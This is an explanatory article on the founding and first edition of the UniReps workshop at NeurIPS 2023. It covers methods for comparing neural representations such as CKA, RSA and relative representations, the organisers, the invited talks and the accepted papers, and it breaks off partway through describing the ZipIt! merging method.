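# The UniReps Workshop: Its Founding and First Edition at NeurIPS 2023

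## The research question behind the workshop

UniReps (Unifying Representations in Neural Models) is a workshop on when, how and why different neural networks, artificial or biological, come to represent the world in similar ways. Its first edition was a one-day event at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in New Orleans on 15 December 2023.

On the workshop's site, *Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (2023), the organisers asked, "When, how and why do different neural models learn the same representations?" Two networks trained on identical data almost never end up with the same internal values, so the question sounds odd without knowing what "the same" can mean here.

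### The same points in different coordinates

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes on a result. When the network is shown a picture, every unit in a layer takes some value, and the list of these values is the layer's representation of the picture. In a brain, the representation is the pattern of activity that the picture produces across neurons. A layer's list of values can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit, called the latent space, so a thousand pictures form a cloud of a thousand points. Much of what later layers can do with the pictures depends on the distances between these points. The cloud's orientation matters much less, and because training starts from random weights, two runs can produce nearly the same cloud in different orientations.

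Take two networks with two units each and show both of them the same four stimuli. Network B's points are network A's points, rotated by 45 degrees:

| Stimulus | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

No unit of A has a counterpart in B. A's first unit responds to stimuli 1 and 2 and stays at zero for the others, while both of B's units respond to all four. The correlation between any unit of A and any unit of B is 0.71 or −0.71. But the distances between stimuli are the same in both networks. For example, stimulus 1 is 2 away from stimulus 2 and 1.41 away from each of the other two.

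A sensible similarity score should come out at its maximum here, and centered kernel alignment (CKA) does. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, took CKA from earlier work on kernel methods and proposed it for comparing neural networks. Write the responses as tables $X$ and $Y$, with a row per stimulus and a column per unit, and centre them by subtracting each column's mean (already zero in the example). In its linear form, the one that researchers almost always use according to *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025), the score is

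$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For the four stimuli, $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ both have 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each has norm $\sqrt{8}$ and the denominator is 8. The matrix $Y^{\top}X$ has four entries of size 1.41. Their squares add up to 8, and CKA is 8/8 = 1.

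Rotation never changes CKA. The numerator also equals a sum over all pairs of stimuli, in which each term is the pair's dot product in A times its dot product in B, and rotation preserves dot products. Stretching one axis, however, can change CKA. Suppose a network C triples A's first axis and puts the stimuli at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). CKA between A and C is only 0.78, even though the next layer could undo the stretch by dividing its weights on that axis by three.

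### Comparing brains

Neuroscientists met the problem of mismatched coordinates earlier, and in a worse form, since no two people share a set of neurons. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) scanned six people as they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. The researchers split each person's scans into two halves and checked whether the pattern for chairs in one half correlated better with chairs in the other half than with another category, such as shoes. Across all pairwise comparisons, the pattern identified the right category 96% of the time. When they removed every voxel (the small block of tissue that a scan resolves) that responded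 most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, accuracy fell only to 94%. So the weak responses also carried information, and it made sense to treat the whole pattern as the representation. But these comparisons were all made within each person. Haxby and colleagues could not make them between people, because the methods for warping one brain onto another were too crude at that level of detail.

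*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes a method, RSA, that avoids the need to match voxels. A researcher computes how different the response patterns are for every pair of stimuli and puts the results in a square table. Eight stimuli give 28 distinct numbers whether the patterns came from 500 voxels or 1,300, so the tables are the same size and easy to compare. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparisons this allows between brain regions and computational models, between successive stages of processing, between brain data and behaviour, between individuals, and between species. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini used RSA to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with fMRI scans of people, which have no common units.

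*What Makes Different People's Representations Alike* (Raizada and Connolly, 2012) used the Haxby data to test how much people's similarity tables have in common. Raizada and Connolly removed the labels from one person's table, tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight labels to its rows, and chose the assignment whose table correlated best with the average table of the other five people. Across all six people, this method got 44 of 48 labels right (91.7%), where guessing would get 12.5%. Accuracy was still 87.5% in a harder version, where they picked the informative voxels separately for each person, leaving between 473 and 1,346 voxels per person and no location common to all six.

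Six people and eight fairly distinct categories are not much to generalise from. The set-up also makes the task slightly easier, because each label is used exactly once, so settling the easy categories narrows the choice for the hard ones. But the second result is difficult to explain unless the relations between stimuli carry over from person to person. *Hyperalignment* describes a technique of the same name that keeps the coordinates, transforming each person's activity patterns into a common space where responses to the same stimulus line up. Machine learning researchers later tried both approaches, either discarding the coordinates or fitting a map between them.

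### Comparing artificial networks

Researchers studying artificial networks had the easier job, since they can record every unit and retrain a network as often as they like. Kornblith, who would speak at the first UniReps, and his co-authors name RSA as an inspiration for their work on CKA. The two methods are closely related. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a result that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to RSA with a "whitened" table, which corrects for correlations between its entries.

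To test CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks (a standard design for images) on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The networks had the same ten-layer architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the researchers looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with CKA, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of the older measures based on canonical correlation. But on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every measure did fairly well and linear CKA had no particular advantage.

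The older measures mostly ignore stretches like the one that separates C from A, and Kornblith and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. They prove that a score which ignores every invertible linear map (any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and shearing) cannot distinguish representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are examples. They also note that training is sensitive to scale, and that the directions of large variation tend to recur from one network to the next. Measuring similarity is still "an ill-defined problem", as they call it, because someone has to decide which differences count.

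None of this explains why separately trained networks should agree. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that for one large family of models they must, within limits. A model in this family turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible answer $y$, and computes probabilities from their dot products:

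$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\!\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}$$

Ordinary image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2 fit this form. The theorem concerns two models, $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$, that give the same probabilities for every input. Under one further condition, $f'(x)=Af(x)$ for some fixed invertible matrix $A$. This equality of representations up to an invertible linear map is called linear identifiability.

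The proof is short. Take two answers $a$ and $b$ and divide their probabilities. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)^{\top}f'(x)=\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^{\top}f(x)$$

Each pair of answers gives one such equation. With $M$ pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, one can solve the equations for $f'(x)$, and the solution is a matrix times $f(x)$. The further condition, called the "diversity condition", is that there are enough independent pairs. A classifier needs at least $M+1$ classes to meet it, which rules out some familiar cases. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Kornblith and colleagues studied has a final layer of 64 units, so it would need 65 classes, but it has only ten. Language models easily meet the condition because they choose among tens of thousands of word pieces.

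Roeder and colleagues also ran experiments, because real networks never make exactly the same predictions and the theorem covers only the last layer before the output. In networks trained on image patches, linear similarity rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, from 64 up to 8,192. They also fed about 2,000 sentences to four sizes of GPT-2 and found the last layers much more strongly correlated than earlier ones. The theory would suggest this result, although the four models fall outside the theorem because they differ in width. Linear similarity also doesn't match CKA, because an invertible linear map can stretch a representation. A and C from the example could therefore make identical predictions and still have a CKA score of only 0.78.

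Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, compared the weights themselves. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a network that performs badly, in part because units that do the same job may be in different positions in the two networks. Reordering the units within a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. ResNet50, a common image network, has about $10^{55109}$ such reorderings. They searched for one that lines up the units of one network with those of the other before averaging. They matched units either by their activity or by their weights. Matching by weights takes seconds and needs no data. A slower method, which learns the reordering by training, did slightly better.

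They measured the loss, the error that training minimises. If it stays low all along the straight line between two networks' weights, the pair has linear mode connectivity. After reordering, the bump in the loss along that line vanished for networks trained on handwritten digits and for widened ResNets on CIFAR-10. Nobody had achieved this before for independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, a far larger photo collection, the bump shrank by 67%. It did not vanish for CIFAR-10 networks of normal width, and Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect. They suspect that the layers of trained networks are linked by more general linear relations, not just by reordering. In the four-stimulus example, for instance, swapping B's two units never produces A. To merge more than two models, the original procedure moves each model towards the average of the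 others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a bad network and proposes merging in pairs instead.

### Relative representations

In the same month as *Git Re-Basin*, September 2022, a mostly Roman group posted a method that needs no map between networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replaced the coordinates themselves:

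1. Choose a fixed list of anchors, which are ordinary data examples. Several of the experiments used 300.
2. Run the anchors and the new input through the encoder, the part of a network that turns inputs into representations.
3. Take the cosine of the angle between the input's vector and each anchor's vector. The list of cosines is the input's relative representation.
4. Train the decoder, the part that turns representations into outputs, on these lists.

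Such a decoder can then take lists from a different encoder if that encoder uses the same or matching anchors in the same order. Joining the first layers of one network to the last layers of another is called stitching, and earlier versions needed an extra trained layer at the join. In the example, if stimuli 1 and 3 are the anchors, stimulus 2 becomes (−1, 0) in both network A and network B, so the rotation no longer affects the result.

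The method assumes that retraining preserves angles, which Roeder's theorem does not guarantee. For example, a fifth stimulus that network A places at (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with stimulus 1, but the stretched network C places it at (3, 1), where the cosine is 0.95. Moschella and colleagues defend the assumption on empirical grounds, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

The main one used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The researchers trained each model five times from different random starts and joined the encoder of one run to the decoder of another. The table gives the mean squared error of the rebuilt images, averaged over four image datasets:

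| | Decoder from the same run | Decoder from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coordinates | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| Relative representations | 2.78 | 8.16 |

Stitching fails with ordinary coordinates. Relative coordinates make the error twelve times smaller overall, and on handwritten digits it falls from 97.79 to 2.83. The paper's claimed improvement of "up to two orders of magnitude" is generous, as the largest ratio for any dataset is about 35. A stitched relative model still has three times the error of an intact one, and relative representations reconstruct somewhat worse than ordinary ones even without stitching.

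Harder swaps gave more mixed results. A classifier trained to judge English product reviews reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, out of 100) of 83 for Spanish, 78 for French and 66 for Japanese when joined to encoders for those languages. It scored 90 with its own English encoder, and between 44 and 54 with the foreign encoders when they used ordinary coordinates, which is about the same as guessing. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations, so the method required some paired data but no further training. Scores could drop sharply between image networks of different designs. One ImageNet classifier fell from 79 with its own encoder to 45 with another network's.

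Five of the paper's six authors went on to run the first UniReps: Marco Fumero, Emanuele Rodolà and Francesco Locatello as organisers, and Luca Moschella and Antonio Norelli as chairs. The sixth, Valentino Maiorca, reviewed for it. The workshop probably grew at least partly out of this work, though the organisers do not say so. Their preface to the proceedings cites the paper as one of 46 references.

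### When, why and what for

*Preface of UniReps* (Fumero, Dominé et al., 2023) sorted the field into three questions. One of them, "when", concerns the patterns under which similar representations emerge in different models. In practice this is largely a question about measurement, because researchers must decide which transformations to disregard before calling two representations similar. The preface cites the CKA paper here.

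The "why" question concerns the causes of similar representations in brains, in artificial networks and across the two. The organisers suggest studying how representations change during learning, whether the task determines them, and how the different solutions training can reach relate to one another. Their example of the task determining representations in artificial networks is Roeder's theorem. This was the least settled of the three questions. The theorem applies to final layers under ideal conditions, and nobody had a comparable result for brains.

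The "what for" question is about what one can build once representations match. Fumero and colleagues list merging, reusing and stitching networks, more efficient fine-tuning, and transferring knowledge between models. They also include a use that links biological and artificial networks, in which a model takes a person's fMRI scan and reconstructs the picture the person was looking at.

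## From first announcement to workshop day, May to December 2023

The organisers began recruiting before NeurIPS had accepted the workshop. On 26 May 2023 Clémentine Dominé, a PhD student at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, wrote to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list to announce an event at NeurIPS, "subject to acceptance" (*UniReps workshop*, Dominé, 2023). She said that some speakers had already agreed to take part, and asked for reviewers and more speakers from machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science.

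By mid-September NeurIPS had accepted the proposal. On 15 September Dominé sent the same list a call for papers, *UniReps Workshop on Unifying Representations in Neural Models* (Dominé, 2023), and UniReps (2023) also sent it to a mailing list for computational neuroscientists. Authors had until 4 October to submit, and the organisers promised decisions by 27 October. Nineteen days was too short for a new project, so the call mostly suited people with work already under way.

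The call listed twelve suggested topics. Several concerned measurement, such as representational similarity analysis and similarity measures for networks. The theoretical topics were identifiability, learning dynamics, linear mode connectivity, and symmetry and equivariance (how a network's responses change when its input is shifted or rotated). The rest included merging and stitching, multimodal learning, and disentangled representations, which give separate coordinates to separate properties such as an object's colour and shape. The call's introduction invited work on biological systems, but none of the twelve topics mentioned the brain. Fumero and colleagues added "Synergy of biological&artificial NNs" when they listed the topics again in their preface to the proceedings.

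Authors could submit new, unpublished results to either of two tracks. The proceedings track took complete papers of up to nine pages, which the organisers published in a dedicated volume. The extended abstract track took up to four pages of early results, "insightful negative findings" or opinion. The volume did not include these abstracts, so authors could present an unfinished idea and still publish the full paper elsewhere. Authors in both tracks presented posters, and the organisers picked some submissions for short talks.

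### Organisers, reviewers and money

Dominé was the only one of the six organisers based in neuroscience. She works on mathematical descriptions of learning in animals and machines, and her supervisor, Andrew Saxe, was one of the invited speakers. The other five came from machine learning. Emanuele Rodolà, a professor of computer science at Sapienza University of Rome, had a background in computer vision and geometry processing and had already co-organised ten workshops. Marco Fumero did his PhD in Rodolà's group and then joined Francesco Locatello's causal learning lab at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, at Google DeepMind in Toronto, studies how networks train and co-wrote a 2020 paper on linear mode connectivity. Mathilde Caron, at Google DeepMind in Paris, trains vision models on images without labels.

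The three chairs, Donato Crisostomi and Luca Moschella for the programme and Antonio Norelli for the panel, were all at Sapienza. Rodolà and Fumero were there too, so five of the nine came from one university. The neuroscience side therefore depended heavily on the speakers and on whoever submitted work.

The reviewers were a more varied group. By the organisers' count, 156 people wrote 474 reviews, about three each. Their employers included Apple, IBM, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich. Many reviewers also had papers in the programme, including Alex Williams of New York University and Max Klabunde of the University of Passau, according to the list of accepted papers in UniReps' *Publications* (2023).

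Google DeepMind and the Gatsby Foundation funded travel and registration support for people who could not otherwise afford to attend. Registration alone typically cost around $500. DeepMind also employed three of the six speakers and two of the organisers. The organisers sent invitations and calls for reviewers through Women in Machine Learning, Black in AI, Queer in AI and LatinX in AI.

### The morning talks

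The workshop took place at the Ernest N. Morial Convention Center, according to PMLR's *Proceedings of UniReps* (2023). After opening remarks at 8:15, three university researchers gave half-hour talks on how natural and artificial systems resemble each other or why they do.

Tom Griffiths, who directs a computational cognitive science lab at Princeton, went first with *Why should we care if humans and machines have similar representations?* (Griffiths, 2023). His group had been testing the resemblance for years. In 2016 he, Joshua Peterson and Joshua Abbott collected people's ratings of how alike pairs of animal photographs were, and tried to predict the ratings from a network's representations. They got much better predictions once they gave each unit its own weight:

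$$s_{ij}=\sum_k w_k f_{ik}f_{jk}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the predicted similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$, $f_{ik}$ is the response of unit $k$ to picture $i$, and $w_k$ is the weight. The weights stretch or shrink the axes of the latent space. So the network already contained much of the information behind people's judgements, but in the wrong proportions.

To show why representational alignment matters, Griffiths promised evidence that machines learn faster when their representations are closer to ours, and that "misalignment can be hazardous". Earlier in 2023, he and Ilia Sucholutsky had compared how well 491 vision models learned from a few examples. The models with the most human-like representations did well, but so did those with the least human-like ones, and those in between did worst. Human-like representations seem to help, but a model can also learn well without them.

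NeurIPS published the abstracts of three invited talks without naming the speakers, but the subjects leave little doubt about who gave each talk. *Symmetry and Universality* fits Sophia Sanborn, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had discussed the same subject that August on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Why Deep Networks and Brains Learn Similar Features with Sophia Sanborn* (2023).

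The talk started from the well-known tendency of very different image networks to learn similar features in their first layers, namely detectors for colour contrast and for small patches of stripes (Gabor filters). Many of these features also appear in the visual cortex. The proposed explanation is symmetry, meaning the transformations that leave a picture's content unchanged, such as moving it sideways. According to the abstract, there is a proof that a network must develop certain features, called harmonics, if its task requires it to ignore a group of such transformations.

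For sideways shifts, the harmonics are waves, and it's easy to see why they are useful. Any signal of $n$ numbers is a sum of waves, and a complex number $X(k)$ records the strength and position of the wave with frequency $k$. Shifting the signal by $t$ places multiplies $X(k)$ by $e^{-2\pi i k t/n}$, which moves the wave but leaves its strength alone. A network that measures only the strengths therefore ignores shifts automatically. Unfortunately it also loses track of how the waves line up with one another. Sanborn's earlier work on "bispectral" networks used a product of three terms instead:

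$$B(j,k)=X(j)\,X(k)\,\overline{X(j+k)}$$

The bar denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the exponent. The three shift factors cancel, so shifts don't change $B$ either, but $B$ retains information about the waves' relative positions.

This explanation is stronger than pointing to similar training data because it lets us predict which features will appear. But it applies only where the task demands invariance. A network that reads digits should ignore small shifts but not a half-turn, which changes a 6 into a 9.

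### Saxe's learning dynamics

Saxe, an associate professor at University College London, had the 9:30 slot. His research on the theory of learning in brains and machines suggests that separate networks might also agree because they learn the same things in the same order. The clearest version of this argument is in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, which he wrote in 2013 with James McClelland and Surya Ganguli.

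A deep linear network has several layers without the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply between them. With two layers, it computes $y=W_2W_1x$. A single matrix could compute the same thing, so the second layer doesn't expand what the network can compute. But it does change how the network learns, because the effect of changing one layer depends on the current weights of the other.

For example, such a network might have to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Saxe and his co-authors used a similar example in 2019. All four items grow, the animals move, and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. These facts form a table of ones and zeros. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table into independent patterns, each with a strength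 $s$. The strongest pattern describes the average item, the next separates animals from plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

If the starting weights are small and line up with these patterns, the network learns each pattern independently. Let $b$ and $c$ be how strongly the first and second layers carry a given pattern, so that the network as a whole carries it with strength $a=bc$. The error for that pattern is $\tfrac12(s-bc)^2$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which gives

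$$\tau\frac{db}{dt}=c\,(s-bc),\qquad \tau\frac{dc}{dt}=b\,(s-bc)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant set by the learning rate. If $b$ and $c$ start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a)$$

Learning is slow at first because $a$ is tiny, then it speeds up, and it levels off as $a$ approaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, the network is halfway there at time

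$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

The $s$ in front matters most, since the logarithm changes slowly. With $a_0=0.001$, the four patterns come out as follows:

| Pattern | Strength $s$ | Half-learned at |
|---|---|---|
| The average item | 2.65 | 1.5τ |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.2τ |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.5τ |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.5τ |

The network learns the broad distinction between animals and plants before the finer ones. The data determine this order, and a second network with different small starting weights will go through the same stages.

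The two networks' hidden layers also end up matching, though giving the same answers doesn't guarantee this. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$ leaves the outputs unchanged but can stretch the hidden representation arbitrarily. Roeder's theorem leaves the same freedom, but training from small weights removes most of it. When the learning steps are small, $W_2^{\top}W_2-W_1W_1^{\top}$ stays constant. It starts near zero, so it ends near zero, and the only matrices $G$ that keep it there are rotations and reflections. The two hidden representations are therefore nearly the same cloud of points in different orientations, and their CKA score is close to 1.

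This was about as complete an answer to the "why" question as anyone had in 2023, but it applies only to very simple linear networks, and real networks are nonlinear. The argument also fails when training starts from large weights, because two networks can then fit the data equally well with hidden layers that differ by more than a rotation.

The talk seems to have addressed the second problem. *When representations align*, the unsigned NeurIPS abstract that fits Saxe, describes a theory for large, flexible networks, whose architecture does little to constrain what they represent. The theory allows the maps into and out of the hidden representation to be any smooth functions. The abstract reports experiments in which the theory described parts of the learning process across a range of architectures. Some behaviour was common to all sufficiently flexible networks, though some depended on the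 architecture. SlidesLive hosts a recording, *When representations align* (2023), dated the day of the workshop.

### The afternoon talks

Three researchers from Google DeepMind spoke after lunch. Simon Kornblith, who had proposed CKA for comparing networks, spoke about *Local and global structure in neural network representations* (Kornblith, 2023). Training reliably puts similar things close together, such as two cats, but has much less influence on how the clusters are arranged, such as whether cats end up nearer to dogs or to trucks. Kornblith reported that this global arrangement matters when a model learns a new task from few examples, and that his group could improve it substantially with a millionth of the data used in the original training.

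The distinction also complicates measuring similarity, because two networks may agree on every item's nearest neighbours and still arrange the clusters differently. Whether they count as similar then depends on which distances a score emphasises. Kornblith had encountered a related problem when he compared networks with people. He, Lukas Muttenthaler and others found, in a study the preface cites, that a vision model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements. The training data and objective mattered much more.

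Eleni Triantafillou's talk, *Reusing pretrained models for learning and unlearning tasks*, addressed the "what for" question. She argued that researchers had put a lot of effort into adding knowledge to trained models and far too little into removing it. Someone may want a model to forget private data, outdated facts or a harmful bias without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Her own research covered both adding and removing knowledge, including methods for learning new categories from a few examples.

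The last abstract, NeurIPS's *A rose by any other representation*, points to Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist by training who studies how people and AI systems generalise. It was the most sceptical of the six. Researchers care about representations mainly because of what a system computes with them, and the abstract gives three reasons why the two can come apart:

- A feature can take up more or less of the representation than its role in the computation warrants, for instance because of how the network happened to learn it.
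- Representations and computations can both change when the system meets a different kind of data.
- Natural systems may not have stable representations at all.

The four-stimulus example shows how the first of these can mislead. Network C triples one axis, which then accounts for 90% of the variance, and CKA gives that axis most of the weight. But the next layer may rely on both axes equally. Two networks could then score as similar because they share a feature that neither uses much, or score as dissimilar even though they compute the same thing. In the abstract, Lampinen doesn't treat this as a reason to give up. If representations are an unreliable guide to computation, it is more surprising that they match as often as they do.

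### Panel, posters and attendance

The programme had 75 minutes of contributed talks and a 45-minute panel between the morning's invited talks and lunch. The organisers wanted the panel to bring AI, neuroscience and cognitive science together and to take questions from the audience. The six invited speakers were presumably the panellists, since the organisers listed them as "Speakers and Panelists". No record of the questions or answers has been found.

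The coffee break and lunch doubled as mentoring sessions, in which junior researchers could talk to senior ones individually. The organisers also offered mentoring during the poster session, which began at 3:30, after the closing remarks. Presenters could opt in to have an experienced researcher assigned to their poster, which guaranteed them at least one informed visitor. Fumero and colleagues borrowed this scheme from Women in Machine Learning and the ICLR conference. NeurIPS (2023) scheduled the workshop to end at 5:15, which left an hour and three quarters for posters.

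The organisers reported that 800 people attended in person and another 50 online, more than they had expected, but did not explain how they arrived at these figures. At least fifteen other workshops ran on the same day, including one on causal representation learning and another on information theory in cognitive systems. People at NeurIPS often move between rooms, so the 800 may include many who stayed for only a talk or two. The organisers also gave no breakdown by field, so the number of neuroscientists who attended is unknown.

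## Accepted papers on comparing and merging artificial networks

PMLR published the proceedings volume, which contains 24 papers and a preface, on 14 May 2024. The extended abstracts are harder to count. A dataset of NeurIPS workshop papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 61 UniReps papers but lacks six that are in the volume. The organisers therefore accepted at least 67 papers, at least 43 of which are not in the volume.

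Some accepted papers had little to do with the workshop's theme, and concerned representations only in the sense that nearly all of deep learning does. In PMLR's volume, *NoPose-NeuS* is about reconstructing 3D surfaces from photographs without knowing where the camera was, and *DisCoV* is about estimating how much electricity each appliance in a home uses. Many others addressed the workshop's questions directly, including two of the contributed talks, one on matching units and one on merging networks.

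### Do individual units matter?

In the four-stimulus example, CKA between networks A and B is 1, although no unit in one has a counterpart in the other. That is the right result if units are arbitrary axes. But some units in image networks detect recognisable features, such as curves, and a score that ignores rotation cannot show whether the same detectors appear in many networks.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, proposed a measure that ignores the order of the units but not rotation. They describe each unit by its list of responses to the stimuli, and borrow from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods as cheaply as possible. Each unit in a network of $N_x$ units sends out $1/N_x$ of the goods, and each unit in a network of $N_y$ units must receive $1/N_y$. The cost of moving goods from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is the squared distance between their response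 lists, $x_i$ and $y_j$. The soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest possible total:

$$d(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the amount transported from unit $i$ to unit $j$. When the networks are the same size, the optimal plan pairs the units one to one. When their sizes differ, some units have to split their amount across several units in the other network, which is why the matching is called "soft".

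The calculation for A and B starts by centring each table of responses and scaling it so that its squared entries add up to 1. A's units become (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5), and B's become (0.35, −0.35, −0.35, 0.35) and (0.35, −0.35, 0.35, −0.35). Pairing the first units together and the second units together gives a squared distance of 0.29 for each pair. Each pair has a weight of one half, so the total is also 0.29, and the distance is its square root, 0.54. Two networks of this size with uncorrelated units would be 1 apart.

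Letting every unit pick its best match is a simpler way to compare networks of different sizes, but it makes a wide network look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams give an example with two three-unit networks that have a correlation of zero with each other and a six-unit network that contains matches for both. Under the simpler rule, each small network correlates perfectly with the large one, while soft matching gives each a score of 0.5.

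Khosla and Williams then tested whether units recur across networks. In pairs of image networks, they gradually rotated one network's representations towards a random orientation and tracked the average correlation between matched units. The correlation was highest in the original orientation and fell steadily with rotation. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no difference on average. The correlation fell in both early and late layers, and for networks that differed in their starting weights, architecture or training data.

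They suggest that the cause is the nonlinear step between layers, which typically sets negative values to zero one unit at a time and so makes the units' own axes special. Saxe's linear networks have no such step, so they have no preferred orientation. The agreement is far from perfect, but it helps explain why reordering units, as Git Re-Basin does, can work at all.

### Shape distances

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021), which Kornblith co-authored, had proposed shape distances for researchers who do want to ignore rotation. A shape distance is the distance that remains after one cloud of points is rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. Shape distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. This makes it safer to sort a large collection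 of networks into clusters.

This approach fits a map between two sets of coordinates. RSA and CKA do without one, and compare tables of how the stimuli relate to each other. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved that in one case the two approaches give exactly the same number. The shape distance equals the Bures distance, which one can compute from the two networks' tables of dot products between stimuli, with no rotation to fit. Physicists already used the central quantity in it, called fidelity, to measure how hard two quantum states are to tell apart. If one expresses the shape distance as an angle $\theta$, then for centred tables

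$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_*}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions). The formula also works when the networks have different numbers of units.

CKA is similar but squares the singular values, so it gives large directions more weight. For A and the stretched network C, the singular values are 6 and 2. Their sum is 8 and the two norms are 2 and 4.47, so $\cos\theta$ is 0.89, while CKA is 0.78. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three, so a CKA score from one study can't be compared with a shape score from another.

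These comparisons require enough stimuli. With only two, any two networks that tell the stimuli apart will match perfectly, because after centring and scaling each cloud is a pair of opposite points, and a rotation can always line up two such pairs. A milder form of this problem remains with larger samples. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, showed that when networks are far apart, the standard estimate of distance tends to be too low, making them look more alike than they are, because the best rotation partly fits coincidences in the sample.

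Pospisil and colleagues also worked out that halving the error takes four times as many stimuli. If the number of units doubles, keeping the error the same may take two to four times as many. This is a particular problem for neuroscientists, who can show an animal only a limited number of pictures. Pospisil and colleagues proposed a new estimator that approximates the sum of singular values from quantities that can be estimated without bias. It had much less bias in simulations and on neural recordings. The user sets a limit on the bias, and a tighter limit makes the estimates vary more from sample to sample.

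### Aligning latent spaces directly

Relative representations also depend on networks sharing a geometry, since they describe each input by its angles to a set of anchors. Lähner and Moeller (2023) questioned this assumption in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*. They computed transformations directly from one network's latent space to another's, which let them try different types. A general linear map worked best, outperforming methods that assume the two spaces have roughly the same geometry. They said it needed no more prior knowledge.

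The result fits Roeder's theorem, which allows two networks to differ by a stretch as well as a rotation. However, a linear map between two 500-dimensional spaces has 250,000 free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation, so it is easier to overfit when there are few matched examples.

Relative representations still have the practical advantage that a single decoder can serve many encoders without a separate map for each pair. But their inventors were already exploring alternatives. At the same NeurIPS, all six presented *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, which also estimates maps directly between latent spaces. Several of them also worked on *From Bricks to Bridges* (2023), which combines several measures of similarity to the anchors instead of relying on angles alone. Both papers came out before the workshop, so they are not replies to Lähner and Moeller, but they also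 depart from the original method.

### Merging networks that do different tasks

Git Re-Basin merges networks that learned the same task. If one network has learned to recognise dogs and another birds, many units in the first have no counterpart in the second, and averaging unrelated units damages both. Stoica, Bolya and colleagues (2023), in *ZipIt! Merging Models from Different Tasks without Training*, got around this by also merging units within each network. Two dog detectors that respond almost identically can become one, which leaves room for a bird detector. For two networks of the same architecture, the method works as follows:

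1. Run both networks on a small set of unlabelled images and record the responses of the $n$ units in the same layer of each.
2. Pool the $2n$ units and compute the correlation between every pair, including pairs from the same network.
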